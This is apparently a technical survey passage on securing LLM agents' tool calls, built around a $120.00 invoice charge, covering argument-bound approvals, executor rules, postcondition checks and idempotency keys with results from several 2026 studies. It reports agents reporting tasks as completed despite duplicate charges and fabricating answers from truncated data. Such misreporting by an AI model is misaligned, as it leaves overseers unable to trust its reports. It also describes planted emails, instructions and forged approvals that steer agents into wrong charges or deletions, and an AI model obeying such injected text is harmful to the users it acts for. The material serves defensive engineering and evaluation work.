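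A language model drafts those rules before deployment, using tool descriptions, normal runs and past attacks. A solver then searches for a form that the rules allow but a stated safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the rules go back for revision. The form has a finite number of possible entries, so the search can cover all of them. However, the search can't check whether the model fills in the form correctly. If a planted email leads the model to label $1,200.00 as coming from the user, the rules will give a verdict that is consistent but based on false information.

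### Approvals for one exact call

Some calls need a person's consent. The MCP specification recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive operations and showing the user a call's inputs before sending it. A manager who sees the inputs and approves a charge of $120.00 has approved the charge only for that amount.

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) proposes tying each approval to the arguments of the call, so that an approval for a refund of 12.00 can't authorise one of 1,200.00. It is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal for an internet standard, and reports no experiments. The executor first puts the arguments into a standard form, so that field order doesn't matter, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes. The approval refers to that digest and also fixes the tool, the destination and an expiry time. Immediately before the call, the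 executor recomputes the digest from the arguments it is about to send. It refuses the call if the digests differ or if an earlier call used the approval.

Das argues that the usual controls leave this gap open. A tool list, an access token and a general consent to "use tools" all determine whether the agent may reach the payment service, but none distinguishes a charge of $120.00 from one of $1,200.00. The draft also covers other routes to the same effect. An agent with a command line as well as the charge tool might send the payment request from there, so the command line must enforce the same check or be unable to make payments.

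A matching digest proves that the arguments are the ones in the approval, but not that the manager read them. If the approval screen shows the model's summary, "charge the outstanding invoice", the manager approves the charge without seeing the amount, even though the digest covers it. The harness should build the screen from the arguments themselves.

### Changes between the check and the charge

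Suppose the manager approves the charge at 10:00 and a colleague removes the $25.00 line at 10:15. At 10:20 the tool call's arguments still match the approval, but the invoice now totals $95.00. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Das's draft deals with part of this problem. Approvals expire quickly and become void when the policy changes, and the executor marks an approval as used and makes the call in one indivisible step. But an edit to the invoice changes neither the arguments nor the policy, so the approval also needs the version number of the invoice the manager saw, and the executor has to compare it with the current version. A second lookup just before the call still leaves a gap of milliseconds in which the invoice could change. To close the gap, the executor can lock the invoice in the company's database before the final check and keep it locked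 until the outcome of the charge is clear.

### What a rejection should tell the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two ways to report an error. A protocol error means that something is wrong with the request itself, such as an unknown tool, and the client may keep it from the model. A tool execution error comes back as an ordinary tool result, which clients should pass to the model. In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) clarified that a failed check on the arguments should be reported as a tool execution error. According to the protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, this is so that a model can learn from the message and retry with corrected arguments.

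Whether a model can correct a rejected call depends on the error message. The specification's example for a flight booking is "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025." It identifies the field and the rule, and it includes the current date, which the model lacked. An example from the Model Context Protocol's developer kit is less helpful. When a model requests weather alerts for "California", the kit returns an error saying that the text is too big and should have at most two characters. A model will probably guess "CA", but it wouldn't have to guess if the message specified a two-letter state code.

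For the $1,200.00 charge, the executor could return this:

```
Not executed. No charge took place.
The amount 1200.00 does not match the total of invoice 4417.
Look up the invoice again and check both its number and its total.
```

The first line matters because the model will later write a report. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less often when a reply said explicitly that the data was unavailable. Saying clearly that nothing happened may help in the same way.

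The message deliberately leaves out the correct amount. Suppose the model meant to charge the same customer $1,200.00 for invoice 4471 but swapped two digits in the invoice number. If the executor replied that the amount should be $120.00, the model could change the amount and charge the wrong invoice, and every check would pass. Sending the model back to the invoice gives it a chance to notice that the invoice number is wrong.

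If the harness refuses a tool call because the agent lacks permission, the refusal should be final and brief, since retrying with different arguments would only be an attempt to get around the rule. The harness should also log every refusal and limit the number of retries.

### What enforcement stops and what it blocks

Most experiments on these checks use attacks with planted instructions or forged approvals. The attack success rate means little on its own, because an executor that refuses every call reduces it to zero.

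A test in Leong's *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) comes close to that extreme. In the corrected version of the study, from October 2026, 18.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and none of 750 succeeded under full enforcement. Full enforcement used a label on each request's source to decide what to block, and it blocked requests before the model saw them. But it also blocked every harmless request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool. Under that rule, an invoice agent could never charge a card at a user's request.

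Leong's sandbox test used a narrower rule. The executor allowed a deletion only with a token for a particular folder, and the model never saw the token. The executor carried out permitted deletions on real files. Three models made 83 attempts to delete something outside the folder, and the executor refused all 83. Deletions that the owner had approved went through in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the shortfall came from a limit on output length that cut off one model's calls, and with a higher limit 144 of 150 went through. So the rule interfered very little with legitimate use. However, when a planted instruction named a target inside the folder, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. Leong did not test what happens when files change between the check and the deletion.

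*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline in which one agent reviews each request and another executes it. In the first attack, a compromised routine replaced the reviewer and approved everything. Every unsafe action ran when there were no further checks, but none ran once the pipeline used signed approvals and a separate policy check in the executor.

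The policy behind that 0% was copied from the labels used to grade the test, so the result shows only that the executor followed its policy. Safin and colleagues therefore wrote a second policy, a list of which actions may touch which resources, without using the labels. Unsafe actions again fell to 0%, and the policy blocked none of the safe tasks. This is better evidence, although the same group wrote both policies, and the second one agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. A company's own rules are unlikely to fit its customers' requests this closely.

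Their second attack planted a forged approval in a document. Under the independent policy, 46.3% of safe tasks failed to run because the reviewing model treated the forged approval as suspicious and rejected them. The policy didn't cause these failures, since the model rejected even more safe tasks (59.3%) when the executor had no checks. No unsafe action ran in either case, so this attack didn't test the policy. Safin and colleagues also gave the first attacker the key that signs approvals. The attacker could then sign an approval for any action, so the signature check alone stopped no unsafe actions. The policy check alone still stopped all of them.

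Zhang and colleagues report the cost in completed tasks most fully. They tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents often have to take legitimate instructions from outside content. The results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent were:

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 6.1% |
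| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov with rules made for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |

On AgentDyn, ActGov prevented attacks in about 8% of attacked runs and lost about 17% of ordinary tasks. That can be a good trade for payments, where a refused charge causes a delay but a fraudulent one loses money. It would be a poor one for an agent that drafts replies. The comparison also favours ActGov, because Zhang and colleagues refined its rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases, over ten rounds of drafting and human review, and didn't use those cases for Progent. With five automatic rounds and no human review, ActGov's completion rate on AgentDyn was 53.3% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the rules and about 30% with either of two other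 models. The last row of the table shows that rules applied to tasks they weren't designed for remain safe mainly because they refuse nearly everything.

### When the rule itself is wrong

A deterministic rule gives the same verdict every time, even when the verdict is wrong. Ravindran and Deochake concede that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and several of these studies contain examples of such errors.

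Leong compared two rules for keeping deletions inside a folder. One checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name. The other followed any symbolic links (file-system entries that point to another location) before making the same check. In 34 attempts, a model tried to delete something through a link that was inside the folder but pointed outside it. The first rule allowed all 34 attempts, and the second refused them all. Another of Leong's rules rejected old records, calculating a record's age by subtracting its timestamp from the current time. It accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because the calculated age was negative.

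A sound rule can also give wrong results if it relies on a bad record. Gurram audited the calls stored as correct for the benchmark's tasks and found that 360 of 945 contradicted the user's request, for example in the product number or the date. An executor that relied on those records would have refused correct calls. When Gurram graded the unaltered runs against those records, measured accuracy fell from 46.8% to 27.5%.

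The rule that a charge must equal the invoice total has a similar flaw. If the customer has already paid a $25.00 deposit, the rule blocks the correct charge of $95.00 and allows the full $120.00. A solver like ActGov's wouldn't find this mistake unless someone had written a requirement about deposits.

These cases don't show that the model is a better judge. In one of Leong's tests, GPT-5.5 never carried out a planted deletion order in urgent, official-sounding language, but it obeyed a calm request for the same deletion 84% of the time. Developers can't easily find or repair that kind of inconsistency, but they can read a rule, test it and correct it once for all later calls, as Leong did with the negative ages. Ravindran and Deochake recommend test scenarios written by independent authors and mutation tests, in which developers break a rule on purpose to see whether any test fails. A company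 can also log a new rule's verdicts before enforcing them. The log would then show the deposit problem as repeated refusals of charges that staff know are correct.

Better rules about arguments would not have prevented the 31 deletions inside the permitted folder, because those calls satisfied every condition. The same could happen with invoice 4417 if the customer has arranged to pay next month and a planted email tells the agent to charge the card today. The tool, customer, amount and invoice status would all be valid. To stop the charge, the executor would need a rule about who may request a charge, a record of the payment arrangement, or approval from someone who knows about it.

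## Checking what a tool returned and what it changed

After a call passes the executor's checks, the tool runs and returns a response. The harness can test whether that response is fit to use and, if the call was a write (a call meant to change something), whether the change happened. It needs both tests because a lookup can run without error but return half an invoice, and a charge can go through even if its response never arrives.

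### Is the result complete?

The simplest test compares the tool's response with an output schema. A lookup of invoice 4417 should return that invoice number, a list of line items and a total. This test catches an error page or a record of another invoice, but not a missing line item, because a list of two items has the same type as a list of three.

A schema check would have passed the truncated read, which was missing half the rows and gave revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor whose code compared answers with the tool outputs and recalculated totals from the retrieved rows. On truncated data, the fabrication rate was 38.3% without this monitor and 40.7% with it. The monitor ran only after an error, and a truncated read doesn't produce one. Even when it did run, recalculating the total would not have revealed the missing rows, because $32,000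 was the correct sum of the rows the agent had received.

A separate count query exposes the gap. Right after the read, the harness sends the database a second query with the same filter as the first:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), SUM(revenue) FROM sales;
```

The count would be twice the number of rows the agent received, so the harness could mark the result as incomplete before the agent used it. The sum would give $48,750 directly. Each reply is a single row, so a limit that shortens long results would leave it intact. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, the truncation fault did not change single-row results. Repeating the original read would not have helped, because the fault damaged the result again on every retry.

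The count has to come from the source, since counting the lines of a truncated copy gives the same wrong number. Both queries should run in one database transaction, or a row added between them will look like a truncation. A matching count doesn't prove that the rows are the right ones. If a faulty lookup returned lines of $40.00, $55.00 and $55.00 for invoice 4417, the count of three would match, but the lines would add up to $150.00 instead of the stored total of $120.00.

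Many services return long lists one page at a time, with a flag that shows whether more pages exist. The harness should read that flag itself and either fetch the remaining pages or label the result as partial. A complete result can also be out of date. If a colleague removes the $25.00 line from invoice 4417 and a cache then returns the old copy, the lines will still add up to the total, but both will be wrong. To detect this, the harness needs the invoice's current version number from the database.

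### Gaps that the tool's text hides

Sometimes a tool's code has the information that a result is incomplete, but the text that reaches the model leaves it out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool fetched at most 20 documents. The archive held 4,772 matches for the year 1920, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)".

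Jeffries gave three models the same tool results in two wordings, the original and one that stated the results' limits. When the output gave the true total, the share of answers with a false claim about completeness fell from 62% to 0%. The share with a false claim about how much text a search had covered fell from 100% to 8%. The clearer wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the instructions. The agents also saw only one tool result and couldn't make another call, whereas a deployed agent could.

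Reviewing models were no better placed than the agents. In one test, three of them judged false answers such as "exactly 20 documents" against the tool's output. For three of the four kinds of defect, they accepted all the false answers under the original wording and rejected all of them under the clearer one. Jeffries then took 46 false answers that agents had actually written and varied what the reviewers were asked and shown:

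| Question to the reviewer | Accepted with the tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

The reviewers rejected every false answer only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. A reviewer who reads only what the agent read can establish at most that an answer is grounded in that material.

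Better wording did little to stop the agent from confusing identifiers. The archive numbered documents and page scans separately, but nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item. Requesting a scan with a document number therefore almost always returned the wrong scan and a success code. Even when the numbers were labelled, 94% of answers to questions about scans contained a false claim, usually a document number presented as a scan number. Code can prevent this mistake more reliably, for example by rejecting a document number where the tool expects a scan number.

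The harness can also damage a complete result on its way to the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined 11,189 tool results from 720 runs of a deployed harness. The harness cut 3,827 of them, breaking the structure of the result every time. It kept only the first 6,000 characters, so a field's position decided whether the model saw it. One field reached the model in 99.3% of the cut results, and another in only 4.7%. If a long invoice had its total at the end, the model would not see the total. A rule that dropped whole rows instead kept every field at every size.

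Completeness checks should therefore run on the full response, before the harness shortens it, and the shortened version should state how much is missing. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, a 2026 audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, compares the tool's own output, the output of the wrapper around it, and the agent's answer. Developers can also look for such faults before deployment. Jeffries gave two coding agents a short prompt asking them to compare each tool's text with what its code did. The agents found twelve further defects in the archive system. On OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the same prompt revealed a tool that reported older messages as "not found" when it had searched only recent ones.

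### Accepting a result only if it passes

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, turn such checks into a general rule. Their system keeps a trusted state, a table of named and typed values that the model uses for later steps. Each tool has a contract in the style of Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for proving programs correct. The contract consists of a precondition P on the trusted state and a postcondition Q on the result. With S for the trusted state and r for the result, the rule is:

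```
accept(S, r) = wellformed(r) and Q(S, r)

new state = update(S, r)   if accept(S, r)
            S              otherwise
```

A result enters the trusted state only if it has the right form and meets the postcondition. Otherwise the system discards it and leaves the state unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that every value a tool adds to the trusted state has passed that tool's contract. Whether the values are true depends on how good the contracts are.

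One sample contract, for a video search, requires a "results" field containing a list of videos, each with a title and an address. A list with half the videos missing would pass. Another rejects a weather report that gives the temperature and conditions but not the humidity, although the user only asked what the weather was like. A useful postcondition for invoice 4417 would check the line count and the stored total.

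Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on MCP-Universe, a set of tasks that use real tool servers. With GPT-5.2 as the model, average success over three groups of tasks was:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full ToolGate | 57.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% |
| Without postconditions | 46.2% |
| Without either | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, the best competing method | 51.5% |

ToolGate also has a retrieval component, which searches a large catalogue for suitable tools and ranks them. Liu and colleagues never removed it, so losing it can't explain the drops in the table, and the contracts evidently contribute a good deal. But they didn't test a version with contracts and no retrieval, so the ablations don't show whether the contracts would help as much without retrieval, or how much of the 5.5-point lead over ToolChain* comes from retrieval.

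The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting bad results either. When a result fails its postcondition, ToolGate runs the next suitable tool on its list. Removing the postconditions also removes these second attempts, which could account for part of the 10.8-point loss. One score without postconditions, 79.6% on a group of 40 tasks, doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks, so it must be an average over several runs or an error.

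Trying the next tool is reasonable for a weather report but dangerous for a payment. Suppose the charge for invoice 4417 goes through, but the response lacks a field that the contract requires. ToolGate would leave its trusted state unchanged and might run a second payment tool, which would charge the customer twice. Rejecting a response doesn't undo what the tool did, so a write such as this payment needs to be checked against the service's own records.

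### A full postcondition for the charge

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is a good model for this check. It is a benchmark that runs agents on copies of workplace services such as Slack and Google Calendar, records the whole database before and after a task, and computes the difference. For each expected change, the benchmark specifies the kind of record, the values of its fields and how many such changes there should be. Any other change counts as a side effect and fails the task, except changes to fields the benchmark ignores, such as timestamps.

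A harness can't copy a payment company's database, but it can list one customer's charges and refunds before and after the call. For invoice 4417, the full postcondition would be:

```
new charges: exactly 1, with
    invoice   = 4417
    customer  = C-2081
    amount    = 120.00
    currency  = USD
    status    = succeeded
    account   = live
other new, changed or deleted charges and refunds: 0
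```

A check that only looks for a charge for invoice 4417 would pass a declined payment, because payment services often store failed attempts as records. It would also pass a charge on a test account, or one that somebody made last week. Requiring exactly one new charge catches a double payment, and the last line catches a refund that nobody requested. That line can also raise a false alarm if a colleague refunds another invoice in the same minute, so a person should look at the mismatch before anyone reverses the refund.

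The expected values must come from the stored invoice. If the harness copied them from the tool call, a mistaken call for $1,200.00 would produce a charge of $1,200.00 and pass, because the check would confirm only that the service did what the call requested.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) also treats checking that a record exists as insufficient. In one of the paper's two test tasks, an agent updates an invoice row, and a partial failure can leave a row with some fields missing. The postcondition therefore requires the row to exist with the right invoice number and amount.

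### True, false and unknown

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues let a postcondition check return true, false or unknown. For example, a check on a charge returns unknown if the payment service doesn't respond to the query or if its response may not yet reflect the charge.

The second case is common, because many services are eventually consistent, meaning a new record takes some time to reach the database or search index that answers queries. Until then, a read-back is stale and can miss a change that has already happened. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) simulated six services and examined episodes in which the service carried out a write but its response was lost, and the agent checked before acting further. The duplicate rate was 13.4% where queries lagged and 0.8% where they were always current.

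Li's simulated mail service takes 120 seconds to show a sent message in search results. If the receipt email for invoice 4417 times out and a search ten seconds later finds nothing, the harness should mark the outcome as unknown and search again after the delay. Agents tend to trust the empty result. Frontier models duplicated writes they could check in about 30% of the episodes where the write had gone through, compared with 13% for writes they had no way to check. When they had no way to check, agents usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened. Li also proves that read-back alone can't settle a timeout when the original request may still be on its way, so waiting for the search index isn't always enough.

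The full postcondition is false both when the charge is missing and when it is wrong or duplicated, so a verdict of false is not enough to justify a retry. The harness should send the charge again only if the records show that no charge exists and none can still arrive. If the service has charged $1,200.00, or $120.00 twice, another charge would make things worse, so the harness should pass the case to a person.

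### Verify before retry

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built these ideas into a wrapper, software that sits between the agent and a tool. When a call ends in a timeout or another ambiguous error, the wrapper pauses and runs the postcondition check. If the check returns true, the wrapper reports success without repeating the call. If it returns false, the wrapper sends the call once more. The wrapper also attaches an idempotency key to every call.

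The experiment compared agents with and without the wrapper, both using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In the first task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The second task was the invoice update. The simulated tools failed at three rates, and at the highest rate 35% of calls timed out after the request had gone out. Each combination of task, failure rate and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300.

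| Task | Faults | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

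Duplicates fell in all six settings, from 74 of 150 runs to 18 of 150 overall. In two settings, both on customer activation, the reduction narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although the paper describes it as significant in all six. The overall reduction is too large to be due to chance, but for several reasons it is less clear what we can conclude from it about the wrapper.

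The baseline agent's prompt told it to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The experiment therefore compares the wrapper with an agent told to make the mistake that the wrapper prevents. The baseline is partly realistic, because some software libraries retry failed requests automatically. When Li added such automatic retries, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. But the comparison doesn't show how much the wrapper adds to an agent that is free to check for itself.

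The success rates also appear to ignore duplicate messages. With the wrapper, the activation task at high fault had 100% success and 20% duplicates, so five customers received repeated effects in runs that counted as successful. These runs passed because the printed postcondition checks only the customer's status and activation date, not whether the customer received a single welcome message, as the task requires. If duplicates counted as failures, the success rate in that setting could be at most 80% for the wrapper and 28% for the baseline.

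A further test on the activation task, at medium fault, separated checking from retrying:

| Version | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking without retrying did slightly better than the full method, so most of the benefit seems to come from not repeating calls blindly. Success and duplicates add up to 100% in every row, which suggests that this test, unlike the main one, counted a duplicate as a failure. The wrapper in the second row never retries, so the duplicates there probably came from the model calling the tool again after the wrapper had reported a failure. To prevent that, a wrapper has to recognise and check repeated calls from the model as well as its own.

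The printed algorithm has a flaw that could cause such repeats. It reads the response only at the start of each pass through a loop, and the experiments allowed one pass. Suppose the charge for invoice 4417 times out and the check finds no record of it. The wrapper sends the charge again, the loop ends, and the wrapper returns "failure" without reading the second response. If the second charge went through, the agent is told that the payment failed and may well charge again. The wrapper also returns "failure" when the verdict is unknown, so the agent isn't told that the outcome is uncertain. The code used in the experiments may differ from the printed version. A corrected wrapper would read the second response, run the check again and report an unknown outcome as unknown.

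### How much newer models gain

Li rebuilt the wrapper to also intercept repeated calls from the model, and tested it on four models from 2026. The wrapper barely changed the share of episodes in which the task succeeded and no action happened twice. That share stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the weakest of the four. Read-backs cannot fix many of the remaining failures. On simpler faults, the stronger models already did what the wrapper does. For example, after a lost response, frontier models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of episodes.

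That care depends partly on the prompt. Each task in Li's study ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates on faults that a read-back can resolve rose from 12% to 22%, mostly among the weaker models. A check in the harness runs whether or not the prompt includes it.

Read-back can also correct what an agent reports. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) ran agents on tasks where the tool's response was wrong, such as a success message when the change had not happened. Giving the agents evidence from a postcondition check reduced incorrect final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough to avoid these false claims. The average reduction was larger when a task had only partly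 succeeded (51.9 points), but that figure is based on only 27 pairs of runs.

Wang's faults included false reports of success, and the printed wrapper would miss all of them because it accepts a success response without checking. In some episodes of Li's simulation, the network delivered a request twice and the agent received an ordinary success message. Frontier models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of these episodes, with no error to prompt a check. Across all episodes that produced a duplicate, agents reported the task as completed 90% of the time. If the harness runs the full postcondition after every charge, including apparent successes, it can find a second $120.00 charge and alert someone to refund it before the agent tells the customer that the payment went through correctly.

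## Preventing duplicate actions with idempotency keys

Suppose the executor sends the $120.00 charge for invoice 4417 and the connection drops before a response arrives. The payment service may have charged the card, may never have received the request, or may still be processing it. If the request included an idempotency key, the executor can safely retry in any of these cases, because the service responds to a repeated request with the earlier result instead of charging the card again.

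### What the service does with a key

The payment company Stripe is a useful example because its documentation covers most of the awkward cases. In API v1, which includes most of the company's interface, the client sends the key in a header called `Idempotency-Key`. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* describe what happens next:

| What arrives | What Stripe does |
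|---|---|
| A new key | Runs the request and saves the response |
| A known key with the same parameters | Returns the saved response and runs nothing |
| A known key with different parameters | Returns an error |
| A known key while the first request is still running | Returns a conflict error, and the client should wait and try the same key again |
| A key that Stripe has already deleted | Runs the request as a new one |

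If Stripe's first response gets lost, resending the charge with the same key returns the original charge number. If the model reuses the key but changes the amount to $1,200.00, Stripe returns an error and makes no second charge.

The saved response can be an error. When a request ends in a server error (status code 500), the charge may or may not exist, and API v1 returns the same error every time the client repeats the key. Stripe tells developers to look up the charge instead of retrying, and to put their own identifier in its metadata so they can match it to their records. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, the newer version runs a failed request again without repeating any side effects and returns an updated response. It also generates a key when the client sends none, but that presumably doesn't protect a client that retries, since the second request would get a different key.

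Keys also expire, after periods that vary widely between services. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in API v1 and recognises repeats for 30 days in API v2. Adyen, another payment company, keeps them for at least seven days but doesn't compare keys across its regional endpoints. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. An agent's run can stop on Friday to wait for a person and resume on Monday. By then a Stripe API v1 key may have expired, and a retry would be a second charge. If a request has gone unanswered for 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one until the client has found out what happened.

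There is no finished standard for idempotency keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version, dated 22 October 2026, is a working group draft that expires in April 2027. Under the draft, a service should return status code 400 if a required key is missing, 422 if a client reuses a key with a different payload, and 409 if the first request is still running. Each service would set and publish its own expiry period for keys.

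Services differ in where they expect the key. PayPal uses a header with a different name from `Idempotency-Key`, and Square recommends a field in the request body. A service that doesn't support the `Idempotency-Key` header may ignore it, so a developer should test each tool before relying on its keys. The developer only needs to send the same charge twice to a test account, with the same key, and count the resulting charges.

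### Why checking first is not enough

Instead of using keys, a harness could check whether the charge exists before it retries, as the verify-before-retry wrapper does. Li proved that this can't always work, because the original charge may commit after the check.

Suppose the charge times out. Either the service never carries out the request, or the request sits in a queue and goes through later. Until it goes through, the harness gets the same evidence in both cases, a timeout followed by a list with no charge in it. In the first case, the only way to complete the task is to send the charge again, so any policy that reliably completes the task must resend it within some time T. If the delay in the second case is longer than T plus the lag before new charges appear in the list, the harness will resend the charge there too, because it has no evidence to distinguish the two cases. The original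 request then goes through as well, and the customer pays twice.

The argument applies to every policy that relies only on what the harness can observe. The harness can avoid duplicates by never resending the charge, but then the customer in the first world never pays. The argument does not apply to a person at the payment company who can see the queue, because that person has information the harness lacks. It also does not apply to a harness that knows the longest possible delay. That harness can wait until the delay has passed, allow for the lag in the list, check the list once, and retry only if the charge is missing. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

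Li's second proposition is that reusing a key is enough to make a request take effect exactly once. It assumes that the service executes the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The harness sends the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it. Every copy carries that key, including one delayed in a queue, so at most one takes effect, and sending until acknowledgement ensures that at least one does.

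Real services only partly meet these assumptions. The service must keep the key for longer than any copy of the request can be delayed, which is much easier with a 30-day window than with a 30-minute one. The proof also assumes that repeating the request eventually produces an acknowledgement. API v1 breaks that assumption because it saves server errors, so the harness could repeat the request with the same key all day and get the same error. The key still prevents a second charge within its window, but somebody has to find out whether the first one went through.

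### How agents handle uncertain writes

Li used LIMBO, the benchmark behind several of the duplicate rates in the previous section, to measure how much this matters. Its tasks include billing customers, announcing software releases and opening support tickets. It makes a chosen write fail in one of twelve ways and grades the run against a ledger of what the services did. A refunded double charge still counts as a duplicate. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal harness and three production ones.

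For the six frontier models, the results depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | What the service did | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Executed the write, but the response never arrived | 0.5% |
| Misleading server error | Executed the write and returned an error | 8% |
| Late commit | Executed the write 90 seconds after the request | 56% |
| Redelivery | Received the request twice, executed both copies and reported success | 74% |

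These rates apply only to runs in which the fault occurred. Runs without a fault produced no duplicates, and LIMBO doesn't measure how often real services fail in each way. A company with a very reliable payment service might see few late commits.

The late commits caused duplicates even when agents checked before retrying. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 submitted an announcement to a simulated LinkedIn, and the request timed out. The agent listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and submitted it again. The first post then went live 90 seconds after the original request, and the agent reported the task as completed.

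Waiting longer often didn't help, because agents counted from when they saw the error instead of from when the write took effect. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late write produced a duplicate. Almost all of them used a read path with a documented lag and waited that long after the error. Suppose a delayed email goes out after 90 seconds and takes another 120 seconds to appear in the Sent folder. An agent that searches after 120 seconds finds nothing, although the customer already has the email.

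Agents without a key did best when they stopped instead of repeating the write. Of the 84 late-commit episodes in which the agent never repeated the write, 99% ended with exactly one effect. This may explain why GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of late commits while Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated 68%. In one recorded run, GPT-6 Astra asked the human operator instead of guessing. Redelivery gives a careful model no error to react to, and duplication rates there were nearly identical, at 74 to 75% for the eight models with complete data.

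Li then changed the services instead of the agents. In the original setup, only two of the eleven writes that needed protection accepted an idempotency key. When all eleven did, agents attached keys in 98% of faulted episodes, and the overall duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9%, and redelivery duplicates from 74% to 7%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, duplicates fell from 35–37% to zero in all four harnesses.

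Correctly reused keys worked, as expected, because the simulated services honour keys perfectly. The more useful finding is that current models use keys without a special instruction when the tool's description offers them. A company that controls its own tools can therefore prevent many duplicates by adding a key field and supporting it properly.

Duplicates are also hard to spot from the agent's report. Agents reported completion after 90% of duplicates. LIMBO's final report has a field for operations whose outcome is uncertain, but in 80% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported completion and left that field empty. Someone who received such a report would have no reason to look for a second charge. With an idempotency key, the retry returns the original charge, so the report the agent would naturally give is accurate.

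### Waiting compared with keys

Checking would be safe if the delay had a known limit, so a harness could assume one and wait. Li tested this with a fixed 90-second delay and with delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours. The guard in the table is a layer in the harness that attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks before repeating an action, and blocks repeats it can't check. The times are in simulated minutes per episode.

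| Policy | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Minutes | Exactly once, varying delay | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, few keys | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Guard, few keys | 32% | 2.2 | 32% | 2.3 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | – | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
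| Keys on every write, with guard | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and known, better even than keys as agents actually used them, but it works badly when delays vary widely. In the test, an hour's wait covered only 82% of the delays and still took more than 30 times as long as keys with a guard. Li chose the range of delays, so these results don't predict how waiting would perform on any real service, but a longer tail of delays would always make it less effective.

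The table also shows that nearly all the improvement comes from the service accepting a key. The guard adds only about two points when every write has a key, and it doesn't help otherwise because its checks can't detect a request that is still in a queue.

### Should the executor reject writes without a key?

Keys still left some duplicates in Li's experiments, and Li's breakdown of the late-commit cases shows where they came from. Agents repeated a late write 490 times under the contract with keys everywhere:

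| Key on the repeated write | Repeats | Share that produced a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The original key | 432 | 0% |
| No key on the first attempt | 56 | 68% |
| A new key | 2 | 100% |

Of about 40 duplicates, roughly 38 followed a first attempt without a key. Adding a key only on the second attempt doesn't prevent the duplicate, because the delayed original request has no key and the service treats the two requests as unrelated.

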